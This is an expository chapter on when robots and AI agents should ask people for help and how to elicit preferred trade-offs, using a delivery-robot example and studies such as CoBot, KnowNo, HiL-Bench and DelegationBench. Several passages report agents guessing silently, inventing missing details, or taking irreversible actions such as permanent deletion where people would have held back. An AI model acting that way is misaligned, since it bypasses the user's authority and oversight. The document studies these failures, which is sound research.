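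The robot's reason for asking affects whom it should ask. If it needs a button pressed, anyone passing can do it. If it is missing a fact, a person could supply it, but so might a calendar or a camera, which the robot can check without interrupting anyone. If it needs to know what w should be, only the people affected by the trade-off, or someone entitled to decide for them, can answer.

### What an answer is worth

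Suppose the robot believes that w is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8. If it does not ask, it should take the route with the lowest expected cost. Each route's cost in the route table changes at a steady rate as w rises, so the robot can calculate each expected cost using the average weight, 0.55. The expected cost is 6.85 for route B, 7.35 for route A, and higher for C and D, so the robot takes B.

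Now suppose someone tells it the weight first. There is a probability of 0.6 that w is below 0.6, in which case the robot takes B. The weight then averages 0.45 and the cost averages 6.15. There is a probability of 0.4 that w is above 0.6, in which case the robot takes A. The weight then averages 0.7 and the cost 6.9. Before hearing the answer, the robot can therefore expect a cost of

0.6 × 6.15 + 0.4 × 6.9 = 6.45

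The answer lowers the expected cost from 6.85 to 6.45, so its value is 0.4. If asking has a cost of k, the robot's total expected cost is 6.45 + k when it asks and 6.85 when it does not, so it should ask when k is less than 0.4. In general, a system should ask when the value of the answer exceeds the cost of asking.

There is a shorter way to get the same figure. The answer changes the robot's route with a probability of 0.4, and when it does, A is cheaper than B by 1.0 on average. An answer that could not change the route would be worth nothing. The robot also doesn't need the exact weight, since learning which side of 0.6 it lies on is worth just as much. (How to choose a good question is a separate problem.)

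Next, suppose the robot already knows that w lies between 0.58 and 0.62. It is evenly split between A and B, so it is less sure of the right route than before. But a wrong guess would be only 0.1 worse on average, and the robot would guess wrong half the time. The answer is therefore worth 0.05, an eighth of its value in the other case, so uncertainty alone is a poor reason to interrupt someone.

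The penalty for asking must be in the same units as the value of the answer. If stopping someone to ask counts as one disturbance, the penalty is 1 − w, even if the question takes no time. This averages 0.45 when w lies between 0.3 and 0.8, which is more than the answer's value of 0.4 for one trip, so the robot should take route B without asking. But a person's preferences usually last longer than one delivery. If the same answer settles two such trips, its value is 0.8 and the robot should ask. With the narrow range, the penalty is about 0.4, and the answer would have to settle more than eight trips to justify asking.

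The robot can use the same calculation to decide whether to ask about a fact. Suppose that w = 0.5 and the robot thinks there is a 30% chance that five of the nine people in corridor A are away. If they are, route A is better than route B by 1.5. Finding out is therefore worth 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45, which is slightly less than the 0.5 penalty for disturbing someone but more than enough to justify checking a calendar. When the robot cannot do something itself, the value of help is the difference between finishing the job and what would happen without help. A robot stuck at the lift cannot deliver the parcel alone, so asking for help is nearly always worthwhile.

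People can also give wrong answers. If the person in the wide-range example names the wrong route one time in five, the robot switches to A correctly with probability 0.32, saving 1.0 on average, and wrongly with probability 0.12, losing 1.5 on average. The value of the answer falls from 0.4 to 0.14.

A more serious weakness is that the robot calculates the value of an answer from its own beliefs, so the rule helps it choose which doubts to raise but doesn't protect against mistakes it is certain about. If it is wrongly certain that w is below 0.6, for example, it will calculate that an answer is worth nothing and never ask.

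### Robots that ask passers-by

*An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* (Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso, 2010) describes CoBot, a mobile robot from Carnegie Mellon University that guides visitors to their meetings and asks them for help on the way. CoBot estimates the probability that it can complete an action and asks for help when that probability is below a threshold. It has no arms, so its probability of picking up a cup of coffee is zero and it always asks for help with that. It also sometimes loses track of where it is, so the probability for driving depends on how certain its position estimate is.

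CoBot keeps many guesses about its position at once. It can be unsure because the guesses are spread out (their standard deviation exceeds two metres) or because they imply different next moves, such as turning or driving straight on. Rosenthal and colleagues compared four rules for asking on an 818-metre course with twelve meetings.

| CoBot asks when its guesses | Questions | Time spent on questions |
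|---|---|---|
| Are spread out | 25 | 200 seconds |
| Disagree about the next move | 38 | 304 seconds |
| Do either | 62 | 496 seconds |
| Do both | 8 | 64 seconds |

CoBot finished the course in 1,692 seconds without asking anyone. It took 2,015 seconds under the rule that led it to ask 62 questions, and 1,653 under the rule that led it to ask eight. The 39 seconds saved are too few to mean much, particularly because the waiting time under every rule is exactly eight seconds per question, which looks more like a standard allowance than a measurement. But the test shows that a robot can lose more time by asking than it gains from the answers.

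The rule that leads to the fewest questions comes close to calculating the value of an answer. In a corridor, CoBot often doesn't know how far along it is, but it would keep going whichever of its guesses was right. An answer would reduce its uncertainty without changing what it does. CoBot asked 16 questions in corridors under the rule that considered only the spread of its guesses, and none under the rule that also required the guesses to lead to different moves.

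These thresholds ignored how much a mistake would matter and how much the visitor minded being asked. Rosenthal and colleagues describe a way to assign each question a penalty, but did not use it in this test. Their trial with five visitors suggests that they should have. CoBot asked each visitor nearly the same number of questions, which one considered about right, three somewhat too high and one far too high. The last was the only one who would not use the robot again, though he said he would if it asked fewer questions.

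*Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks* (Rosenthal and Veloso, 2012) studies how the robot CoBot can get help using the lift, which it cannot do alone. Someone already waiting at the lift can press the buttons with little effort, but the robot may wait a long time for someone to arrive. Alternatively, it can drive to an office and ask someone to leave their desk. In a survey of fifty people, most said that the robot should try the lift first. Their willingness to help depended on whether they were in a meeting, how recently the robot had asked them and how often it asked.

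CoBot therefore waits at the lift for a while and then picks the office with the lowest expected cost. In slightly simplified form, that cost is

travel + a × [ask + h × (walk + u + (1 − e) × F) + (1 − h) × F] + (1 − a) × F

Here a is the probability that the person is in, h that she agrees to help, and e that her help works. "Ask" is the cost of interrupting her, which depends on the three factors from the survey, and "walk" is the cost of her trip to the lift. The term u covers her annoyance if someone else turns out to be at the lift, and F is the cost of trying elsewhere.

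A more distant office can be the better choice if the robot is more likely to get help there. Suppose failing to get help has a cost F of 10, each minute of travel adds 1, and the other costs are the same everywhere. An office one minute away where the robot gets help half the time has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6. An office three minutes away where it gets help nine times in ten has an expected cost of 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.

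Rosenthal and Veloso use the solution to a puzzle about renting or buying skis to decide how long the robot should wait for help at the lift. It waits for about the time it expects to need to fetch someone from an office, then goes to fetch them. If fetching someone takes three minutes, the robot should have help within about six.

In a simulation, waiting at the lift took five minutes on average on one floor and ten on another. Going straight to the offices nearly always took less than three minutes. The combined method took a time between the two, and it halved office visits on one floor and cut them by a fifth on the other.

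The trial with the real robot is harder to interpret. CoBot first completed 66 trips between floors by only waiting at the lift, and found help after one minute on average because people were curious about it. When the researchers later tried the combined method, the novelty had worn off and the robot waited 190 seconds on average before going to look for someone. Rosenthal and Veloso note that this is shorter than the five to ten minutes they had predicted if the robot only waited, but it is longer than the one minute they had measured earlier.

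This method models the burden of interrupting people in more detail than the 2010 rules. It has no separate term for the task's urgency, though a designer could raise F for an urgent parcel. The Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's project page, *CoBot Mobile Service Robots*, describes the robots as aware of their perceptual, physical and reasoning limitations. These limitations don't include not knowing what people want, and neither experiment tested whether CoBot could recognise that it needed to know this.

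### Whether a person can help

A person who is present may still be unable or unwilling to help. In *Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Cámara, Moreno and Garlan (2015) model a person's participation with three properties. Opportunity is whether the person is on site and free. Willingness is the probability that they will carry out the task in their present state, and capability is the probability that they can do it successfully with their level of training.

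One example is a system that collects data from wind and solar plants. When new devices join the network, the system needs another computer to handle them. It can activate one automatically, which is quick and adds capacity for 80 requests per second. Or it can text an operator, who takes longer but can also rearrange the existing devices, which adds capacity for 150 requests per second.

In the model, an operator's willingness falls steadily from 1 to 0 as her stress rises from 0 to 10. Her capability is 1 if her training level is above 0.8, a third of the training level if that is below 0.4, and equal to the training level in between. Her probability of success is her capability times her willingness. An operator with a training level of 0.7 and a stress level of 2 succeeds with a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If she fails, the system activates a computer automatically, but has lost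 time.

Cámara and colleagues calculated how well each strategy would do for every combination of stress and training. Performance counted for 80% of the score and running costs for 20%. The automatic strategy scored 112.75, and the strategy with the operator averaged 114.66. The strategy with the operator was better in about 45% of cases, and choosing the better strategy in each case raised the average to 118.17.

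The paper describes this as a 7.94% improvement over the automatic strategy, but its averages give only 4.8%. The larger figure compares the better strategy with the worse one in each case, and the strategy that involves the operator is sometimes the worse one.

These are calculations from assumed formulas, and no operators took part. The score accounts for the stakes, so the system involves a person only when doing so improves the expected result. But the score doesn't include the burden the request places on the operator. Her stress matters only because it makes her more likely to fail, so the system might still send the message to a highly stressed operator if she were very well trained.

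The operator in this example carries out a change that the system has already chosen. Cámara and colleagues leave cases where a person makes the decision to future work. The same properties would matter in those cases, since someone who is distracted or doesn't know the building is more likely to name the wrong route, which makes her answer less useful.

### Keeping every plausible action

Some robots take instructions in ordinary language and use a language model to plan. The model can be wrong even when its confidence is high, so the robot can't rely on low confidence alone to decide when to ask for help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents a method called KnowNo that checks the model's confidence against past cases. The robot keeps every action that this check finds plausible. If only one remains, the robot takes it, and if several remain, it asks a person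 to choose.

The language model first proposes up to four possible actions, to which the program adds "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which is right, and its probability for each letter serves as its confidence in that option. To decide how much confidence is enough, the researchers collect N past situations in which they know the right option. For each, they calculate a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option, so a high score means that the model did badly. If the permitted failure rate is ε, they sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position

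⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Calling this score q, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q.

Suppose the delivery robot has nine past trips for which people said which route they wanted, and the language model's confidence in that route was 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. Each trip's score is 1 minus that confidence, so the scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. To include the right route at least 80% of the time, the robot uses the eighth-lowest score, because (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. That score is 0.70, so the robot keeps every route with a confidence of at least 0.30.

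For a new trip, the model might give route B a confidence of 0.55 and route A 0.35. Both meet the threshold, so the robot asks. If the confidences are 0.75 and 0.20, only B meets it, and the robot takes that route. A success rate of 90% would require using the ninth score, 0.90. This would lower the threshold to 0.10, and the robot would ask in both cases.

The guarantee holds because the new trip is of the same kind as the nine old ones, so its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all the scores are ranked. In eight of those places, it is no higher than the eighth-lowest old score, so the robot keeps the right route. This is true even if the model's confidence is inaccurate. When Ren and colleagues used a language model with less reliable confidence, the robot still reached its target but asked for help 86% of the time instead of 67%.

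However, the argument requires the new situations to come from the same mix as the old ones. If people chose those nine routes during the holidays, the guarantee would not cover exam week. The guarantee is also an average, so a robot could meet a target of 80% and still fail every time in some rare kind of situation. With only nine examples, the result also depends heavily on which ones happened to be collected. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and made the threshold strict enough that the target would hold for 99% of such collections.

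For the whole task to succeed, the person must answer correctly, the text given to the model must describe the surroundings correctly, and the robot must be able to carry out the action. In an office kitchen test with a target of 85%, the robot had the right plan in 87% of trials but completed 76% of the tasks. Without help, it completed 51%.

KnowNo also asked for help often, in 67% of the kitchen trials, though a simpler method with the same rate of correct plans needed it in 81%. In another test, the robot sorted food according to a person's tastes, which it knew only in part, and asked at least once in 92% of trials. The researchers had made the instructions ambiguous on purpose, so a robot with clearer instructions should ask less. The sorting test is closer to the problem of an unknown weight than anything in the CoBot experiments.

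KnowNo treats every mistake as equally bad. With a threshold of 0.30, a robot that is 75% confident in one option acts without asking, whether a mistake would put an apple in the wrong bin or a metal bowl in the microwave. If it is evenly split between routes A and B, it asks, even if the answer is worth only 0.05. The user can set a stricter target, but the robot then also asks more questions about harmless choices. The method accounts for the burden of interrupting a person only by trying to keep the list of options short.

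### When language-model agents stay silent

Language models now also run agents, programs that write code, edit files or send messages on someone's behalf. These agents can ask that person a question at any time, and several recent tests measure whether they do when their instructions are incomplete.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) adds three to five gaps to each of 300 programming and database tasks. Some gaps are missing facts, such as the definition of "quick" in a request to count "quick pit stops". Others are ambiguous requests or contradictory instructions, such as a question about schools in northern California that names schools in the south. The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions, but the colleague gives the missing information only if the question addresses one of the gaps.

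The database results below are for four models from early 2026. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that addressed a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
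| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

The two GPT models mostly guessed instead of asking. Gemini found more of the gaps, but nearly two thirds of its questions didn't address any of them. No model solved more than 10% of the programming tasks. On those tasks, Claude asked about only a third of the gaps, and three quarters of its questions addressed none.

The drop in solved tasks overstates how much silent guessing usually hurts performance, because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could almost never solve without the missing information. In ordinary work, many guesses are right or don't matter. Some of the questions counted as useless may also have been sensible ones the designers hadn't foreseen.

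Trinh and colleagues score agents by combining the share of gaps they find with the share of their questions that are useful, so an agent cannot score well by asking about everything. An agent that finds four of five gaps with fifty questions scores only 14.5%. But every gap and every question counts the same, so the score doesn't reflect how much an answer is worth. The benchmark also requires each gap to have a single correct resolution, which rules out questions about trade-offs that people may reasonably settle differently.

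Agents often fail to ask in other tests too. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each ran 100 sessions on office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude did ask, their first question came about halfway through the session on average. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which agents tended to invent missing details when using tools.

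A late question can be reasonable, because many gaps become visible only once the work has begun. When Trinh and colleagues had Claude read the database tasks without looking at the databases, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. Similarly, the delivery robot may not discover that it needs a trade-off until it reaches a crowded corridor.

### Stakes and permission

An agent may also need permission, even when it knows all the facts. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) distinguishes asking which of two files the user means from asking whether the agent may permanently delete one. The need for permission overlaps with uncertainty about which trade-off the user wants, since she might refuse because she values the file more than the space it takes up. But permission also concerns authority, so a good prediction that she would agree doesn't always entitle the agent to go ahead.

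Three computer science students judged what the agent should do in each of the benchmark's 156 short scenarios, and Pochampally compared their majority verdicts with the choices of ten models. Depending on the model, the agent acted in 20% to 59% of the cases where the students would have held back, and held back in 19% to 29% of the cases where they would have acted. The models therefore differed much more in how often they wrongly acted than in how often they needlessly held back. The students' verdicts are an unreliable standard, though, because all three agreed on only about half the scenarios.

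Matched pairs of scenarios, meant to differ in a single feature, test more directly whether the models consider how bad a mistake would be. The rate at which the models acted fell by 17 to 63 percentage points when the action could not be undone, and by 0 to 65 points when the stakes were higher. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the students more than any other model did, but its behaviour did not change in any of the twelve pairs about stakes. It may have learned which requests usually call for a question without weighing what could go wrong.

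These figures depend heavily on which pairs are counted. In 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes and reversibility, something else changed as well. When Pochampally left those pairs out, the effect of higher stakes fell from 42 to 12 points for GPT-5.6 Sol but rose to 100 for Claude Opus 4.8.

All ten models stopped to ask less often when they carried out a task with tools than when they judged an action somebody else proposed. One model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Part of the difference may be harmless, because the models carrying out the task did not see the proposed action and could choose a milder one, such as moving a file to the trash. Even so, a designer cannot assume that a model will stop to ask where it said a model should.

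Explicit rules help a great deal. Three of the models decided correctly in at least 97% of cases when a written policy settled the matter. A designer can therefore require an agent to ask before it permanently deletes anything. Such rules work for situations the designer can foresee, but organic systems are also supposed to cope with unforeseen ones.

Training may help with those. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models that had only been told to ask either asked every time or asked vague questions. They therefore train a model with a reward for how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, and a separate reward for asking only when the request is ambiguous. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model on their score, and it asked better questions and solved more tasks. However, a reply can make the right answer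 much more probable without changing the outcome much, as when w lies between 0.58 and 0.62. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes a stricter condition, under which the agent asks only if it expects the reply both to reduce its uncertainty and to improve what it does next.

### A coding agent in use

Benchmarks give the system a colleague who answers immediately and never tires of questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studies real users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it.

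In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, the most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Other reasons were to get diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), obtain passwords or access (12%), and get approval (11%). The delivery robot's reasons for asking all seem to occur here too, and choices between approaches often involve trade-offs.

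The study doesn't show that the agent asked at the right moments. Harder tasks presumably contain more decisions, so asking twice as often could still be too little. Anthropic warns that some questions may be unnecessary and that product features may affect how often the agent stops. Claude also assigned the reasons and levels of complexity, and nobody measured whether the users' answers changed the result.

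Many experienced users seem to prefer letting the agent proceed and objecting when something goes wrong, which suggests an alternative to having the agent ask. New users let the agent work without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users who have completed 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

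This lets the system ask fewer questions, but it relies on someone watching and still being able to correct mistakes. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because users can test and review it before releasing it. The delivery robot's recipient is probably not watching the corridor, and by the time she objects to route A, the robot may already have disturbed all nine people.

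## How a system finds out which trade-off people want

Once the delivery robot has decided that asking about the weight w is worth interrupting someone, it has to choose a question. Few people could give a number for w, but most can compare two options, and some comparisons help the robot more than others.

### Two questions

Suppose again that w is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8. The robot could ask, "Should I take route A or route B?" From the answer, it learns whether w is above or below 0.6, so the question is worth 0.4, as much as learning w exactly.

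The robot could also ask, "Would you disturb one more person to save one minute?" Someone who says yes has a weight above 0.5. The probability of this is 0.6, the weight then averages 0.65, and the robot takes route A at an expected cost of 7.05. If she says no, the weight averages 0.4 and the robot takes route B at an expected cost of 5.8. Before hearing the answer, the robot can expect a cost of

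0.6 × 7.05 + 0.4 × 5.8 = 6.55

This is 0.3 less than the 6.85 the robot expects without asking. The question is worth 0.1 less than the first one because the robot gives route A to people whose weight lies between 0.5 and 0.6, who would rather have B. They would disturb one person to save a minute, but route A disturbs one and a half people for every minute it saves.

A robot designed only to learn as much as possible about w would ask a question whose answer depends on whether w is above 0.55, the midpoint of its range. That question is worth 0.375, slightly less than asking about the two routes. The ranking could change if the robot had many trips ahead, each with its own switching point.

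Nobody can answer the question about routes without knowing the times and headcounts for both, so the robot first has to explain the trade-off.

### Learning from comparisons

If people always answered correctly, each answer would cut off part of the range. Since they sometimes make mistakes, a robot should shift its belief and not rule anything out. Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2020), in *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization*, represent the belief as a probability density over the possible weights and update it after each comparison with Bayes' rule:

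new belief in w ∝ old belief in w × probability of this answer if w is correct

The robot started with a probability of 0.4 that w is above 0.6. If people name the right route four times out of five and this person says A, the probability rises to 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12), or about 0.73.

People are presumably more likely to slip when two options are almost equally good. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, allow for this by assuming that a person compares her true valuations plus some random noise. For the delivery robot, that gives

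P(she says B) = Φ((cost of A − cost of B) / (σ√2))

where σ is the size of the noise and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With σ = 1, someone whose weight is 0.3 says B 98% of the time. The figure is 76% for a weight of 0.5, 50% for 0.6 and 8% for 0.8. Hearing "B" therefore makes low weights much more believable than high ones, but the change is gradual.

Zintgraf and colleagues use a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates how much a person would like each possible outcome and how uncertain that estimate is. The method doesn't assume that people add up objectives with fixed weights. At each step, the program shows an option that might improve on the best so far. It also uses the fact that people want more of every good thing. It starts with the assumption that all objectives matter equally and drops it after five questions. It also adds imaginary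 comparisons with the best and worst conceivable outcomes, which the person never sees.

One study compared several kinds of question. In pairwise questions, the person chooses between her current favourite and a new option. In ranking, she inserts each new option into an ordered list. In clustering, she picks a favourite and sorts the rest into groups. With simulated users and five objectives, pairwise questions gave the worst results, especially when answers were noisy. Ranking generally did best, because the program also learns how the options other than the favourite compare with each other.

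The advantage disappeared with real people. Fifty online workers chose among job offers that differed in salary, days of working from home and length of probation, with one minute for each kind of question. They answered about 15 pairwise questions in that time but only 8 to 10 of the others, and ended up with similarly good jobs whichever kind they answered. Most preferred ranking, though it took slightly more effort and fewer of them felt that the program understood them. The researchers told the workers which preferences to act out, which let them score the results but meant that the study did not test people who have not yet made up their minds.

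The last test used traffic lights, the standard example of an organic system. Zintgraf and colleagues simulated two hours of rush hour in a busy part of Amsterdam with 256 settings and measured 11 objectives, such as delays and queues in different directions. They removed settings that were worse than another in every respect, leaving 75. Two experts from the city searched these for the best one. Both preferred ranking and found the tool useful.

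The two experts arrived at the same setting when they ranked options but at different settings when they answered pairwise questions, so at least one expert's favourite depended on how the program asked. With only two people and no way of knowing their true preferences, the test can't show which method was right, but it suggests that people's answers depend partly on how the question is asked.

### A choice that no weight explains

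Suppose the robot shows someone all three Pareto-optimal routes, and she picks C, which takes eight minutes and disturbs seven people. If the robot assumes a weighted sum, no weight can explain her choice. Route C has a cost of 7 + w, which is less than the cost of A only if w is below 0.5, and less than the cost of B only if w is above 0.67.

If the robot allows for mistakes, it will conclude that she probably made one. Asking more questions about weights will not help, because each answer only narrows down a number that doesn't describe what she wants. The robot will eventually take A or B and explain its choice using a rate of exchange that she never had.

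Her choice may be sensible. She may have a meeting in eight minutes and gain nothing from getting the parcel sooner, and the building's manager may complain when a trip disturbs more than seven people.

Whether route C is worth having depends on whether people care about the long-run average or about each trip. Alternating between A and B gives better averages than C, and Zintgraf and colleagues rely on mixtures of this kind to keep the set of options small. But half the trips would take ten minutes and the other half would disturb nine people, so a good average doesn't help someone who has to get to a meeting.

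### Asking for acceptable levels

The robot can ask the person what levels of time and disturbance she would accept, instead of asking her to compare options. *ParetoChat* (2026), which presents a language-model interface for choosing among trade-offs, traces this approach to a 1982 method by Andrzej Wierzbicki. His idea was that people can often state desired levels more naturally than exact weights. The list of levels is called a reference point. The program finds a Pareto-optimal option close to that point or better, and the person either accepts it or changes her levels and tries again.

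Suppose a person sets target levels of eight minutes and seven disturbances. In the simplest version of the method, the robot calculates how far each route falls short of each level and picks the route whose worst shortfall is smallest.

| Route | Minutes over 8 | People over 7 | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | −4 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 3 | −2 | 3 |

The robot takes C. It can also explain why without mentioning a weight: C is the only route that meets both levels.

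This method can find every Pareto-optimal option. If the person states the exact values of a Pareto-optimal route, that route's worst shortfall is zero. Any route with different values is worse on at least one objective, so its worst shortfall is greater than zero.

Weights have not vanished entirely, however. The table treats a minute over the limit as equal to a person over the limit. The standard formula, as Misitano, Afsar and colleagues (2022), in *Towards explainable interactive multiobjective optimization*, give it, divides each shortfall by the range of that objective among the Pareto-optimal options. For the robot, that range is four minutes for time and six people for disturbance. (The formula also adds a small term that breaks ties.)

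The division can affect which route the robot takes when no route meets both levels. If the person asks for seven minutes and four disturbances, B and C tie at a worst shortfall of 3 in the simple version. After the division, B scores 0.75 and C scores 0.5, so the robot takes C. An explanation of that choice should include the division, because the person never said that going four minutes over the limit is as bad as disturbing six people over the limit.

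### Is a single number enough?

Route C bears on a dispute about how to build intelligent systems in general. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise a single numerical reward. As their critics quote them, they held that one reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk. They regarded methods with several separate objectives as solutions to special cases, which a solution to the general problem would also cover.

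Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that having several rewards is the more general case. A single reward is a special case of it, so a method for several rewards also works for one, but not the other way round. They also point out that some Pareto-optimal options, such as route C, are not the best under any set of weights.

That argument works better against fixed weights than against single numbers. An engineer could give the robot one reward at the end of each trip, equal to the negative of the worst shortfall. With levels of eight and seven, the robot would get 0 for C and −2 for A or B, so it would learn to take C. To do this, it would only have to keep count of the minutes and people so far.

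Limits on averages are harder to capture. Suppose deliveries must be as fast as possible while causing at most six disturbances per trip on average. The best policy is to toss a coin between A and B. But the expected reward of a coin toss is the average of the rewards for A and B, so it can never be higher than both. At w = 0.6 both routes earn the same reward, so taking A every time scores as well as the coin toss, even though it breaks the limit. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes this argument more generally, using the example of an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a limit. The paper concedes that having several drives isn't enough to refute the single-reward view, since a fixed formula can combine them.

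Absolute priorities are another difficult case. If no saving of time could justify any increase in the risk of injury, no finite weight on injuries is high enough for every possible situation. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) identifies a condition under which preferences of this kind require a reward with at least two parts. The delivery robot is unlikely to have this problem because, with only four routes, a large enough weight would give the same choice as an absolute priority.

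The practical arguments of Vamplew and colleagues seem more important than their mathematical ones for a system that has to explain itself and ask for help. They argue that even if a single number could produce the right behaviour, somebody would have to find it, and a robot that has only that number can't tell a person what it gave up. They also argue that a system with separate objectives can detect when it is too unsure which trade-off people want and leave the decision to them. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory, and the system recognises an animal but has never had to weigh an animal's safety against human safety, damage and production. They propose that the system should ask a responsible person or shut down safely, and if there is no time for either, it should act and report what it did. They did not test this proposal.

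The same problem affects systems that learn from people's comparisons. *LEMUR* (2026) notes that standard training on human feedback reduces all comparisons to one reward, which can mix up different criteria. It instead proposes collecting feedback on each objective separately and learning a reward from each. The delivery robot can count minutes and people without this feedback, but the feedback would help with an objective that only people can judge, such as whether the robot seemed rude.

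### Which level to relax

A person who states the level she wants for each objective may not know what to change when she dislikes the result. If the trip is too slow, she can ask for a faster one, but something else has to get worse, and with many objectives it is hard to see what. Misitano and colleagues built R-XIMO, a program that lets her name the objective she wants to improve. It then suggests which of her other levels to relax and can explain why.

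The program works this out with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the stated levels. Suppose someone asks for ten minutes and three people, gets route B, and wonders why the trip takes so long. For comparison, take levels of six minutes and nine people, which lead to route A, and change one level at a time, using the scaled shortfalls:

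| Time level | People level | Route | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 | A | 6 |
| 10 | 9 | C | 8 |
| 6 | 3 | C | 8 |
| 10 | 3 | B | 10 |

Raising the time level from six to ten adds two minutes at either people level. Lowering the people level from nine to three also adds two minutes. Each change therefore accounts for two of the four extra minutes. If the effects depended on the order of the changes, the Shapley value would be each change's average effect over all orders.

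R-XIMO estimates such effects for every level on every objective by comparing against many alternative levels. It then identifies the rival, which is the level that most harmed the objective the person wants to improve, and suggests tightening the level for that objective and relaxing the rival. With two objectives, the rival is always the other objective's level, so the suggestion is useful only with three or more.

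Misitano and colleagues tested the suggestions on a river-pollution problem with five objectives and a car-design problem with three. They started from random levels, changed them in different ways and recorded whether the chosen objective improved. These are the results for the river problem with the standard formula, when each change to a level was 20% of the objective's range. A negative change in the objective is an improvement.

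| What the program changed | Chosen objective improved | Median change |
|---|---|---|
| Tightened its level and relaxed the rival | 86.5% | −13.75% |
| Tightened its level only | 81.5% | −4.78% |
| Tightened its level and relaxed another at random | 75.1% | −4.79% |
| Relaxed the rival only | 71.9% | −2.01% |
| Relaxed another at random only | 50.6% | 0.00% |

The first row shows a larger improvement than the second, as expected, because giving something up should make room for improvement. Comparing the first row with the third is fairer, because both involve giving something up. The improvement is nearly three times as large when the program relaxes the rival, so the choice of which level to relax matters. In the car problem, with the same formula and size of change, that choice made little difference (−8.12% against −7.61%).

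With another formula for the car problem, following the suggestion succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 76% for tightening the one level alone. The tests counted only gains in the chosen objective and did not measure whether a person would have thought the gain worth the loss.

R-XIMO had one real user, an expert in Finnish forest management. He had to balance income from timber, carbon stored in the trees and the quality of the habitat for animals. At one point he wanted a better habitat and expected to lose income in exchange. R-XIMO suggested accepting a lower level of stored carbon instead. He did so, and the habitat improved by 1.7% and income rose by 1.3%, while stored carbon fell by 1.6%. Later the program suggested giving up more carbon to raise income, but he refused because he did not want to lose any more.

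He liked the suggestions and thought they had saved him time, but there was no session without them for comparison. He ignored the explanations because they were too long. They were meant to show why the program singled out one objective over another, and he said he had not always understood that.

Wohlrab reports a similar pattern for a tool that explains robot routes and asks people for their priorities. Everyone who rated the tool found comparing paths helpful, but only 57% found a written contrastive explanation helpful. These percentages are consistent with a group of only seven people, so the evidence is weak. Still, a robot asking for people's priorities might do better to show two routes on a map than to describe them.

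More recent work lets people guide the search with less effort. *Preference Guided Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation for Accessible Route Planning* (2026) describes a route planner whose users say only which objective they want to improve or are willing to relax. The program then sets limits that guarantee an improvement and looks for a Pareto-optimal route within them. If the delivery robot had shown route B and the person wanted a faster one, the program might look for a route under ten minutes that disturbs fewer than nine people. Only C qualifies, so this method can find it too. The researchers designed the interaction together with its intended users.

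*Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) uses two kinds of limit, so someone could say that she would like eight minutes and could not accept ten. Its user study compared four ways of giving feedback when choosing a magazine cover. As in the job-offer study, participants looked for a trade-off that the researchers had described to them.

R-XIMO's software family now includes XLEMOO, a method whose explanations can help an engineer see what to build, whereas R-XIMO helps her see what to ask for. DESDEO's *How to use the XLEMOO method as an interactive optimization method* demonstrates XLEMOO on the car problem, where the explanations are rules about the thickness of the car's reinforced parts.

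### People who disagree

So far only one person has answered, but the person waiting for the parcel and the people in the corridor may want different trade-offs. Suppose the recipient's weight is 0.9 and a colleague's is 0.3. Their average is 0.6, the weight at which routes A and B tie. The next table shows how much worse each route is for each person than that person's favourite.

| Route | Recipient's extra cost | Colleague's extra cost |
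|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3.0 |
| B | 3.0 | 0 |
| C | 1.6 | 2.2 |

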